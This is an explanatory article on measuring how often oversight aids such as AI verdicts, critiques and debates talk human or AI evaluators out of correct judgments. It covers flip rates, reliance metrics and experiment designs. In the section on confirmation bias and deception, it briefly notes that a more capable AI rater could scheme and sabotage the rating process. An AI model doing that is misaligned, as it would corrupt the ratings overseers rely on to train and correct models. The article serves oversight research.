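# Measuring how often oversight aids talk evaluators out of correct judgments

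## What does it mean to talk an evaluator out of a correct judgment?

An evaluator is a person or AI model that judges whether an AI system's output is good or bad. Evaluators often get help, such as a second model's verdict on whether an answer is correct, or a list of the answer's possible mistakes. This help can raise the number of correct judgments overall, but it can also lead an evaluator to abandon a correct judgment for a wrong one. An average score doesn't show how often that happens.

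AI output needs checking because AI systems still make mistakes that look like correct work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents, buggy code and wrong medical diagnoses. Hallucinations (false or invented statements) have become less common, but leading models still give some wrong answers with full confidence. Developers also need to check output because they train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if raters approve whatever looks good, models will learn to produce things that look good. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, and then measure how well raters do.

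People recruited online judged single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Working on their own, with free use of web search, they were right only about three times in four, and large programs and long proofs are harder to check than single sentences. These limits explain the interest in what Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call rater assistance, in which an AI points out flaws or does part of the rating. The hope is that people can keep checking AI systems even in areas where the systems have become better than they are.

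An oversight aid is anything shown to an evaluator to help them judge. The simplest is a bare verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate", sometimes with a confidence score. A critique lists what seems to be wrong with the work. Evidence consists of quotations, search results or data, and leaves the conclusion to the evaluator. Another aid, usually called debate, presents one text arguing for "accurate" and another arguing for "inaccurate", and the evaluator picks between them.

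The DeepMind assistant could produce nearly all of these at once. In a sample output, it splits a sentence about strawberries into the claims that they contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of a person's daily needs. It then quotes web pages on each claim, explains its reasoning, and gives the verdict "Accurate" with 95% confidence. The researchers could show raters any part of this and hide the rest.

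### The four outcomes

Suppose an AI has written that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. Trained fact-checkers have marked the sentence accurate, and their label serves as the ground truth, the reference answer for scoring. A rater first judges the sentence without help (the unaided judgment), then looks at the aid and judges it again. Each judgment can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

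One rater might think the sentence accurate, see in the aid that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg of vitamin C while an adult needs 40 mg a day, and stay right. Another might mark the sentence inaccurate, believing that only citrus fruit has much vitamin C, then see the same figures and correct the answer, which is a helpful flip. A third might have the same belief about citrus, distrust the figures or never open them, and stay wrong.

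The remaining outcome requires the aid to make a mistake, and the sample output contains material for one. One of the sources it quotes puts fresh strawberries anywhere between 5 and 50 mg per 100 grams. An aid could pick out the 5, compare it with the 40 mg an adult needs, and conclude that the sentence is "inaccurate". A rater who had correctly marked the sentence accurate might then see a real number from a real source, decide the first answer was naive, and change it. This is a harmful flip, meaning that the rater was right without the aid but wrong with it.

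In this example, the harmful flip is a false alarm because the evaluator rejects sound work. If the sentence had been false and the aid had supported it, a harmful flip would have led the evaluator to miss a flaw.

Medicine has for years called this "negative consultation." *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, uses the term for cases where a person abandons an accurate judgment in favor of a system's wrong output. Changes in judgment can be sorted just as well when the evaluator is a machine. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) compares AI judges' verdicts with and without a cue about the work, and counts "harmful" and "helpful" flips.

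### Automation bias, and errors of silence

The best-known explanation for harmful flips is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) traces the term to a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which students worked on a simulated flight task. On some tasks, students with unreliable computer advice made more errors than students with no advice, and people often followed the advice even after hearing that the tool was not fully reliable. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

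Automation bias leads to errors of commission, where the evaluator acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the evaluator misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both in one experiment, in which participants acted on the prescribing software's false alerts and overlooked dangerous prescriptions when it raised no alert. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) extends the idea to AI evaluators by testing whether a language model that looks for security holes in code relies too heavily on a scanning tool's assurances.

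An oversight aid can talk an evaluator out of a correct judgment through omission, without arguing against it. Suppose a critique correctly flags a mistake in the second sentence of an answer but doesn't mention another in the fourth. A reader who would have found the mistake in the fourth sentence without help may fix the flagged one and stop, even though every statement in the critique was true. Reassurance may be the riskiest output, since according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. These losses are hard to see if the critique was on the screen from the start, because the reader never gave an unaided answer to compare with the final one.

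### Over-reliance is a different count

Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, stress that it is a behavior, not a feeling. A programmer who accepts insecure code from an AI has over-relied on it, whatever they think of AI in general. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues add that people typically over-rely without intending to hand over responsibility.

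This sounds like another name for a harmful flip, and it isn't. Go back to the rater who thinks only citrus fruit has much vitamin C. That rater marks the sentence inaccurate, then meets the bad aid, the one that fixed on 5 mg, and finds that it agrees. The final answer is "inaccurate". The rater has gone along with a wrong aid, so this is over-reliance, yet the aid has cost nothing. Without it the answer would have been wrong anyway. (A better aid might have rescued the case, but that is a complaint about a missed gain.)

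Researchers disagree on whether a rater who was already wrong, and then received advice that agreed, has over-relied on that advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. About ten followed a traditional view, which counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten followed a newer view, which leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The review lists all eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision, and comparing these with the four outcomes shows how the views differ.

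| Unaided judgment | Aid | Final judgment | Outcome | Over-reliance, broad sense | Over-reliance, narrow sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Stayed right | No | No |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Harmful flip | No | No |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Stayed right | No | No |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful flip | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful flip | No | No |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Stayed wrong | No | No |
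| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Helpful flip | No | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Stayed wrong | Yes | No |

Over-reliance and harmful flips overlap in only one case, when an evaluator who was initially correct follows a wrong aid. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) both use "over-reliance" only for that case. The first paper explains that if someone already agreed with the AI, nobody can tell whether they relied on it.

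The second row is unusual because the evaluator and the aid were both right, yet the final answer was wrong. This happens in practice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) tracked people who answered questions with an AI model's help. With GPT-4o, the better of the two models it tested, most switches from a right answer to a wrong one happened despite correct advice. The study attributes these switches to friction in the interaction. No definition of over-reliance covers them, because nobody followed a wrong aid.

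Questions with more than two possible answers make over-reliance even harder to define. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, and counts any switch to a wrong AI answer as over-reliance. That includes switching from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer, even though the person had no correct judgment to lose. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that with a thousand possible labels for an image, a person may reject the AI's wrong label and pick another wrong one. The last row of the table would count this as broad over-reliance, even though the person didn't follow the AI. Harmful flips avoid both problems, because counting them requires knowing only whether the evaluator's judgment was right without the aid and whether it was right with it.

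### Confirmation bias and deception

Confirmation bias, in its ordinary sense, is the habit of giving too much weight to evidence for what one already believes and too little to evidence against it. It makes flips of any kind less likely. A rater with strong confirmation bias would barely respond to an aid that disagreed, and would keep their initial judgment whether it was right or wrong.

The two biases can still combine. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants showed no general tendency to follow an algorithm, but were more likely to follow its negative assessments of people from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This is called selective adherence, where people follow a machine's advice when it matches what they already believe.

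The literature also uses "confirmation bias" for something close to the opposite. Goddard lists it among earlier writers' names for automation bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* uses the term in its title for the tendency of AI judges to shift their verdicts toward a cue, even a weak and hedged one. It is safer to go by what a study measured than by what it called the result.

Deception is a property of the aid or its maker. Jain and colleagues keep humans involved partly because a more capable AI rater could scheme and sabotage the rating process. But a deceptive aid can fail to change the evaluator's correct judgment. An honest aid can also mislead, as the one that focused on 5 mg of vitamin C did without lying. In debate, one of the two arguments supports the wrong answer by design, even though no one is scheming to deceive the evaluator.

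### Reasonable trust can end in a wrong answer

A careful evaluator can also abandon correct judgments. On the 1,918 sentences in the DeepMind study, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and the average human rating was right 75.1% of the time. A rater who knew only those two numbers would raise their score by siding with the AI whenever they disagreed, but they would also make a harmful flip every time they were right and the AI was wrong.

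Agreement between advisers is another sensible reason to change one's mind, because two sources that agree are usually better evidence than one. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied teams that could consult two AI systems when answering questions. The teams seldom gave up a correct first answer, but they did so far more often when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

A good track record can have much the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Twelve of the next forty were wrong, and the radiologists' accuracy fell steeply on those twelve, even among the most experienced. The researchers had arranged the good start, and the suggestions did not come from a real product,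 so the result is little evidence of how often such errors happen in clinics. It does show how people can come to trust an aid on decent evidence and then be misled by it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a similar finding from a review by Lyell and Coiera, that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

*In Search of Verifiability* distinguishes between grading reliance by outcome (whether the aid turned out to be right) and by strategy (whether following it made sense given what the person could know at the time). The radiologists did badly by outcome, but perhaps not so badly by strategy. A harmful flip is defined only by outcome, as a change from a correct judgment to an incorrect one, whether or not anyone is to blame.

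Many flips have less flattering causes, such as avoiding effort. In an experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on tedious questions that a careful person could get right alone, where even an incorrect suggestion seemed to act as a shortcut past the careful reading. People who take that shortcut may just be tired of reading, rather than confident in the AI.

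Harmful flips put complementarity at risk, where a human and an AI together judge more accurately than either does alone. A team achieves this by keeping the answers that only the human had right and gaining those that only the AI had right. Harmful flips reduce how many of the human's correct answers the team keeps.

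## Why can average accuracy rise while correct judgments are being lost?

An aid raises average accuracy whenever it causes more helpful flips than harmful ones, so accuracy can rise even when there are many harmful flips. For example, *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference, two programs that return a ranked list of possible diseases after a doctor types in a patient's findings. The participants, who ranged from fourth-year medical students to faculty physicians, each took nine difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses on their own, used one of the programs, and then wrote a second list. A list counted as correct if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere on it.

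After the loss of one participant's data, 215 people and 1,935 pairs of lists remained. The true diagnosis was on 764 lists before the consultation and on 879 after it, so accuracy rose from 39.5% to 45.4%, a net gain of 5.9 points. The full count looks like this:

| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Wrong before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
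| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

Friedman and colleagues called the 232 gains positive consultations and the 117 losses negative consultations. They gave the losses as 6.0% of all cases, but only 764 lists had a correct diagnosis to lose. People who already had the correct diagnosis on their list dropped it 15.3% of the time.

Dropping a diagnosis from a list is less serious than settling on a wrong one. The study also had no group that reconsidered its lists without the software, so some of the 117 may be changes that people would have made anyway.

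### The net-gain identity

The general rule takes a few lines of algebra. Say an evaluator judges N cases and gets a share *a* of them right without help. That makes *a*N right judgments and (1 − *a*)N wrong ones. If *h* is the harmful flip rate, the evaluator loses *ah*N right judgments after seeing the aid. If *g* is the helpful flip rate, the evaluator gains (1 − *a*)*g*N. Subtract the losses from the gains and divide by N:

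net gain = (1 − *a*)*g* − *ah*

This equation holds by arithmetic for any set of before-and-after judgments. For the diagnostic programs, *a* is 39.5%, *g* is 19.8% (232 out of 1,171), and *h* is 15.3%. The first term is 12.0 points and the second is 6.0, and their difference, allowing for rounding, is the 5.9 points that the study reported.

Multiplying out the brackets gives *g* − *a*(*g* + *h*), so the net gain shrinks steadily as unaided accuracy rises. It reaches zero at the break-even point:

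*a* = *g* / (*g* + *h*)

On average, the aid raises the accuracy of evaluators whose unaided accuracy is below this level and lowers it for those above. The break-even point for the diagnostic programs is 56%, so if the two flip rates had been the same for better diagnosticians, anyone who listed the right diagnosis more often than that unaided would have done worse with the programs. Friedman and colleagues found the largest improvements among students. That fits the identity if the students had fewer correct lists to lose, though they may also have been readier to take suggestions.

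### Evaluators who are usually right

A careful rater who is right 95 times in 100 makes only five mistakes, so an aid that leads the rater to fix 60% of them gains three correct judgments. If the same aid leads the rater to abandon just 4% of the right judgments, the loss is 3.8, and accuracy falls. To break even, the share of mistakes fixed (*g*) has to be *a*/(1 − *a*) times the share of right judgments abandoned (*h*), where *a* is the rater's accuracy without the aid. That ratio is 1 for a rater who is right half the time and 19 for the rater in this example.

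Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the same equation for language models that revise their own answers with no outside aid, only an instruction to look again. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, solved 17.4% of a set of school arithmetic problems on its first try. Its revisions fixed 35.0% of the wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of the right ones, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. The larger Llama-3.1-70B started with 89.3% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions right. It also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The small model was more than three times as likely to spoil a right answer, but the net changes alone would make it look like the safer reviser.

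A net change near zero is even less informative. One model in Zhang's records had 533 right answers both before and after revision, with no flips in either direction. Another went from 1,220 to 1,216 through 27 helpful flips and 31 harmful ones.

In Zhang's pair, the helpful flip rate stayed the same while unaided accuracy and the harmful flip rate changed. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* has a case where both flip rates stayed nearly the same and only unaided accuracy changed. It divided 667 people into thirds by how well they answered questions alone, then estimated how GPT-4o's help changed their answers:

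| Skill group | Wrong to right, share of all questions | Right to wrong, share of all questions | Helpful flip rate | Harmful flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 40.7% | 6.2% | 69.5% | 14.9% |
| Middle third | 33.5% | 8.0% | 68.1% | 15.7% |
| Highest third | 23.6% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 14.2% |

The most skilled people had about the same harmful flip rate as everyone else. Counting flips as a share of all questions makes them look the easiest to mislead, because they had more right answers to give up. These figures come from a statistical model fitted to the answers, not from a direct count of flips, but they follow the identity closely. With *g* near 70% and *h* near 15%, the break-even point is about 82%. The highest third were right about two times in three on their own, which is below that point, so they still gained, but less than the others.

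A break-even point applies only to cases like the ones it came from. GPT-4o's users went from right to wrong on 7% of answers for the easiest tenth of questions and 10% for the hardest tenth. People have fewer right answers to lose on hard questions, so the harmful flip rate must have risen by more than the difference between those figures. An aid that does no net harm on easy questions could still do net harm on hard ones, even with the same evaluators.

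### The measures researchers use instead

Most researchers who study how people take advice from AI report neither flip rate. They have measures of their own, which can give very different impressions of the same data. Suppose a rater marks 100 sentences as accurate or inaccurate, sees an aid's verdict on each, and answers again. These numbers are invented:

| First answer | Aid | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
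|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 66 | 64 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The rater starts with 80 right answers and ends with 83, after eleven helpful flips and eight harmful ones. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for most of the usual measures. Applied to this rater, they come out as follows, with over-reliance in both its broad and narrow senses and the harmful flip rate added for comparison:

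| Measure | What it counts | Divided by | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the aid | All cases | 85/100 = 85% | The first answer, and whether the aid was right |
| Switch fraction | Answers switched to match the aid | Cases where rater and aid first disagreed | 16/28 = 57% | Whether the switches were improvements |
| Over-reliance, broad sense | Wrong final answers after wrong advice | Cases with wrong advice | 11/20 = 55% | Whether the rater was right to begin with |
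| Over-reliance, narrow sense | Right answers given up for wrong advice | Cases where rater and aid first disagreed | 6/28 = 21% | How many right answers the rater started with |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final answers in those cases | Cases where rater and aid first disagreed | 18/28 = 64% | Whether the rater kept a right answer or gained one |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice | Cases where the rater was wrong and the advice right | 10/14 = 71% | Every loss |
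| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept against wrong advice | Cases where the rater was right and the advice wrong | 8/14 = 57% | How common such cases are, and losses after right advice |
| Harmful flip rate | Right answers that became wrong | Cases where the rater was right | 8/80 = 10% | Every gain, and whether the advice was wrong |

The agreement and switch fractions are the least useful for finding losses, because they count switches to right and wrong advice alike. The rater switched to right advice ten times and to wrong advice six times. If those numbers were reversed, the agreement fraction would still be 85% and the switch fraction 57%, but final accuracy would be 75% instead of 83%.

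Something close to this happened in He and colleagues' own experiment. They gave people logic questions with AI advice that was right two times in three. Between two batches of questions, some participants took a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. Among those who had underestimated their own scores on the first batch, the agreement fraction rose only from 68% to 70% and the switch fraction from 47% to 48%, but accuracy fell from 73% to 55% and RSR from 72% to 30%. Part of that fall probably reflects unusually good luck on the first batch, because the researchers picked this group by its results there. A study that tracked only agreement and switching would have missed the fall.

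*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAIR and RSR to quantify the narrow view of reliance. Both exclude every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so they measure only how well people accept right advice (RAIR) and resist wrong advice (RSR).

RSR still can't show how many right judgments an aid costs. The invented rater gave in to 43% of the wrong verdicts that challenged a right answer, which sounds alarming, but there were only 14 such cases. The link between RSR and the harmful flip rate is:

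*h* = *w*(1 − RSR) + (1 − *w*)*f*

Here *w* is the share of the rater's right answers for which the aid gave wrong advice, and *f* is the share of the remaining right answers that the rater changed to wrong ones even though the aid agreed with them. For this rater, *w* is 14/80 and *f* is 2/66, so wrong advice contributes 7.5 percentage points to the harmful flip rate and right advice contributes 2.5. Two aids with the same RSR could lead raters to abandon very different numbers of right judgments if one aid made more mistakes.

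Researchers sometimes combine the two rates into one number. Ibrahim and colleagues found that past work had reported them separately, added them, taken their ratio, or kept them as a pair. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses a ratio, dividing the rate at which people accept right advice by the rate at which they accept wrong advice. The invented rater's score is 71% divided by 43%, or about 1.7. A rater who mostly ignored the aid, with rates of 20% and 12%, would also score about 1.7.

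RAIR and RSR are worth reporting separately. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested explanations that pointed to similar examples. People who saw them had a higher RAIR than people whose explanations listed important features, and a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, and a combined score could easily have shown little or no change.

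Plain accuracy was the most common measure in the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, reported by 16 of them. Thirteen reported over-reliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR, eight the agreement fraction, eight the switch fraction, and five accuracy after initial disagreement. The review's formula for RSR has the same sum in the numerator and denominator, an obvious misprint that would make every score 100%. None of the formulas in the review's appendix divides by the number of judgments that were initially correct. Yet 20 of the 22 studies asked for a first answer before showing the advice, so most of the researchers already had the data to calculate a harmful flip rate.

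### Was the evaluator wrong to switch?

Everything in the table above grades a decision by its outcome. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this is a poor way to judge whether someone relied on an AI appropriately, because a person who sensibly trusts a better adviser will still sometimes give up a right answer.

Earlier work contains a contradiction about whether people should follow AI advice more or less. When a human-AI team does worse than the AI alone, it seems people should have followed the AI more. But when researchers sort the team's errors by outcome, they often find that most of the damage came from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed it less.

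Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing the real person with an ideal decision-maker. The ideal decision-maker sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the likelier one. They then calculate how well it would do if it had to side with the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but could still choose the best cases for doing so. The drop in its score is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between that lower score and the real person's score is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

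The invented rater disagreed with the aid 28 times, switched to the aid's answer in 16 of those cases, and ended up with 18 right. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the ideal rater always knows which side is right. It would switch 14 times and get all 28 right. If it had to switch 16 times, two of those switches would be wrong, and it would get 26 right. So of the invented rater's ten errors, two come from following the aid too often and eight from following it in the wrong cases.

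Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a designer would have done little good by telling them to trust the AI less. In another experiment, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from knowing the human's answer. In a setting like that, harmful flips mostly result from following the more accurate judge.

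The critique is right that zero harmful flips is a poor target, since an evaluator could reach it by ignoring every aid. The count is still needed, because reliance loss and discrimination loss compare the evaluator with an ideal, while harmful flips compare the evaluator's aided judgments with the ones they would have made unaided. An evaluator who always follows a far more accurate AI could have almost no loss of either kind and would still lose every correct judgment on which the AI was wrong. If some of those judgments were about the most serious flaws, whoever runs the oversight protocol would want to know.

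The framework also requires an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right in each case. When every case is a different piece of text, Guo and colleagues can only put upper and lower bounds on the ideal score. The framework assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, so it can't account for the two times the invented rater abandoned a right answer that the aid had supported.

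### What a study should report

A study should publish at least the two-by-two table of right and wrong judgments before and after evaluators use the aid. Friedman and colleagues reported enough figures to fill one in, so readers can still calculate the harmful flip rate decades later. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) similarly reports losses and gains alongside the net change. It gave AI models all the evidence they needed to answer a set of questions, with or without a hint worded as if by a confident assistant. With the hint, one model lost 102 correct answers and gained 18, and its accuracy fell by 16.1 points.

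Both flip rates should be reported with their denominators. 6.0% and 15.3% both accurately describe the same 117 lost diagnoses, and a reader who sees either rate without its denominator can't tell what it is a percentage of.

The table then needs to be split by whether the aid was right, because average accuracy depends heavily on how often it is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) pooled ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time, and found that its correct advice helped more than its wrong advice hurt. A less accurate AI could have done more harm than good. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* also reanalyzed answers from 1,621 people in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. People with AI advice did better on average than people without it, but worse on every question the AI got wrong.

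A combined score for appropriate reliance can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied AI advice based on more than one kind of input. Breaking the advice into its parts raised appropriate reliance overall but also made people less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

The split also helps show why one aid does more damage than another. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people switched from right to wrong answers on 12.3% of questions with Llama-3.1-8B and 8.6% with GPT-4o. When the advice was wrong, the two groups made these harmful switches at fairly similar rates, 12.9% and 10.0%. But Llama was wrong far more often, on 58% of questions compared with 31% for GPT-4o. A more accurate model would prevent much of the damage to Llama's users. It would help GPT-4o's users less, because they made most of their harmful switches after correct advice.

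The split lets a reader estimate what would happen if an aid got worse. Suppose the invented rater responds to advice in the same way, but the aid gives twice as many wrong verdicts, both on sentences the rater first judged correctly and on those the rater first got wrong. The rater would then lose about 14 right answers and gain about 8, turning a net gain of three points into a net loss of six.

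## How should an experiment be designed to detect these losses?

To count a harmful flip, researchers need the same evaluator to judge the same case twice, once with the aid and once without. The first judgment can affect the second. A rater who has read a critique can't then judge the case as if they hadn't, and a rater who has just marked a sentence "accurate" may want to defend that answer. Researchers use three main designs, and each can distort the count differently.

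| Design | What it measures | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage: answer, see the aid, answer again | Every flip, case by case | The first answer changes how people use the aid |
| Separate groups: some evaluators get the aid, others don't | Net gain, plus upper and lower limits on harmful flips | Individual flips stay unknown |
| Two sessions: the same evaluator judges the same case with and without the aid, some time apart | Every flip, mixed with ordinary inconsistency | Evaluators remember the first session, or their standards drift |

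### Answering before and after the aid

The two-stage design sorts every judgment directly into one of the four outcomes. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it.

In most real jobs, people don't record a verdict before seeing the AI's, as they do in a two-stage test. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) suggests that stating a decision just before seeing the AI's may make people less inclined to follow it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* suggests that people who see the advice from the start have less reason to engage with the question, which can make over-reliance artificially high. Both papers imply that people resist the AI more after answering first, but which setup is artificial depends on the job the experiment is meant to imitate. If a company's raters see the AI's verdict as soon as they open a case, a two-stage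 test will probably underestimate how many correct judgments they lose.

Asking readers for a judgment before they see the critique also hides errors of omission. A critique might flag a mistake in the second sentence of an answer and miss one in the fourth. In a two-stage experiment, the reader checks the whole answer before the critique appears, finds the mistake in the fourth sentence, and probably still remembers it when reading the critique. In ordinary use, the same reader might never have checked that far.

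Participants may feel too bound by their first answer, but they may also rush it if they know help is coming. Rushing lowers their unaided accuracy and makes the aid look better than it is. The experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* offered bonuses for correct answers at both stages, so participants had a reason to try the first time.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition* compromised by having participants judge every case without the AI, then judge the same cases again, in random order, with the AI's predictions. Putting other cases between the first answer and the aid should weaken the urge to defend that answer. However, the aided round always came second, so any benefit from practice would make the aid look more helpful than it was.

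### What separate groups leave unknown

Another approach is to split evaluators into two groups at random, give the aid to only one group, and ask everyone for a single answer on each case. Nobody commits to an initial answer or sees a case twice. The difference in accuracy between the groups estimates the aid's net gain. This design can't count how many answers the aid flipped, because each person answers under only one condition.

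Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out how much an experiment like this can reveal about any kind of intervention, such as a new version of a website. If half the users shown each version click a button, the experiment can't distinguish a change that affected nobody from one that made half the users start clicking and the other half stop.

For oversight aids, the limits take only a few steps to derive. Let *a*₀ be unaided accuracy, *a*₁ aided accuracy, and *H* the share of all cases that are harmful flips. An aid can only spoil judgments that were right to begin with, so *H* is at most *a*₀. Every harmful flip ends in a wrong answer, so *H* is also at most 1 − *a*₁. If accuracy fell, harmful flips must account for at least the size of the fall, so *H* is at least *a*₀ − *a*₁. Together:

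max(0, *a*₀ − *a*₁) ≤ *H* ≤ min(*a*₀, 1 − *a*₁)

In the experiment with diagnostic programs, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 45.4%. If those figures had come from two separate groups, *H* could have been anywhere from 0, with no correct lists becoming wrong, to 39.5%, with every correct list becoming wrong and wrong lists becoming correct in 45.4% of all cases. Comparing the lists made before and after using the programs showed that *H* was 6.0%.

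Recruiting more people doesn't narrow the range. Kallus proves that these are the tightest limits the two averages allow, even with unlimited data. What does help is splitting the cases by something known about them in advance, working out the limits for each kind of case, and then averaging. Suppose half the cases were easy and half were hard, with these invented accuracies:

| Cases | Unaided accuracy | Aided accuracy | Lower limit on *H* | Upper limit on *H* |
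|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 70% | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| Hard half | 9% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 9% |
| All cases | 39.5% | 45.4% | 1.6% | 12% |

The overall accuracies haven't changed, but the range has narrowed from 39.5 points to about 10. It no longer includes zero, because the aid must have done some harm on the hard cases.

When many evaluators judge each item, an experimenter can treat every item as its own kind of case. If 95% of unaided raters get a sentence right and only 20% of aided raters do, then the aid flipped between 75% and 80% of raters from right to wrong on that sentence. These limits stay wide on items where both groups split fairly evenly. Kallus shows that the limits meet only when, for every kind of case, one group's answers are all right or all wrong.

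### The same evaluator on two occasions

Radiology researchers have long used the third design to test whether a new kind of image helps doctors see more. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 110 such experiments. In 68 of them, a reader's memory of the first viewing could have affected the second. Only 22 of the 68 used counterbalancing, where half the readers start with one condition and half with the other. Another 14 showed everyone the conditions in the same order.

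Most of these experiments also put a gap between viewings. The median was 14 days, but some gaps were a single day and six experiments had none. Haygood and colleagues cite research in which readers' memory for medical images was only slightly better than chance after gaps of a few minutes to a few days, and no conscious memory remained after 50 days. A vivid argument might be easier to remember than one scan out of forty, so these gaps may be too short for critiques and debates.

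Counterbalancing works well for comparing average accuracy, because each condition benefits equally from coming second. It works less well for counting flips. A rater who answers unaided first may remember that answer and repeat it when the aid appears, and a rater who sees the aid first may remember its conclusion and give that as the "unaided" answer. Both effects make the two answers more alike, so swapping the order for half the raters doesn't cancel them out, and the experiment will probably undercount flips in both directions.

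The order of the sessions still matters for knowing what kind of memory could affect the results. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes marking suspected abnormalities. The researchers had made the boxes by hand but presented them as an AI's output. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same X-rays without the boxes. Anyone who remembered a box could have used it in the unaided session. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, which tested software for spotting growths on CT scans of the colon, had a better design. Its experienced readers read every case three times in random order, at least a month apart, once without the software and once with each of two ways of using it.

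A long gap causes a different problem, since people may learn, get tired of the task, or become stricter between sessions, and these changes would look like effects of the aid. Practice before the first session can at least reduce the learning. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* (Nuutinen and Leskelä, 2023), which covers 29 experiments on machine-learning aids, lists training and practice rounds among the important parts of a design, along with randomization and having the same clinicians work both with and without the aid.

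### The noise floor

People also change their answers for no particular reason. Suppose a rater knows the answer to 70 sentences out of 100, is firmly mistaken about 10, and guesses on the other 20. Half the guesses are right, so the rater starts with 80 correct answers. If an experimenter asks again and the rater guesses afresh, about five of the correct guesses turn wrong and about five of the wrong ones turn right. Without any aid, the harmful flip rate is then about 6% (5 of 80) and the helpful flip rate about 25% (5 of 20).

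This background rate of change is called the noise floor. Measuring it requires a control group that answers twice, with the same cases, wait and request for a final answer, but no aid. If evaluators lose 9% of their correct judgments with the aid and the control group loses 4% without it, the aid accounts for 5 percentage points of the loss. The helpful flip rate needs the same correction.

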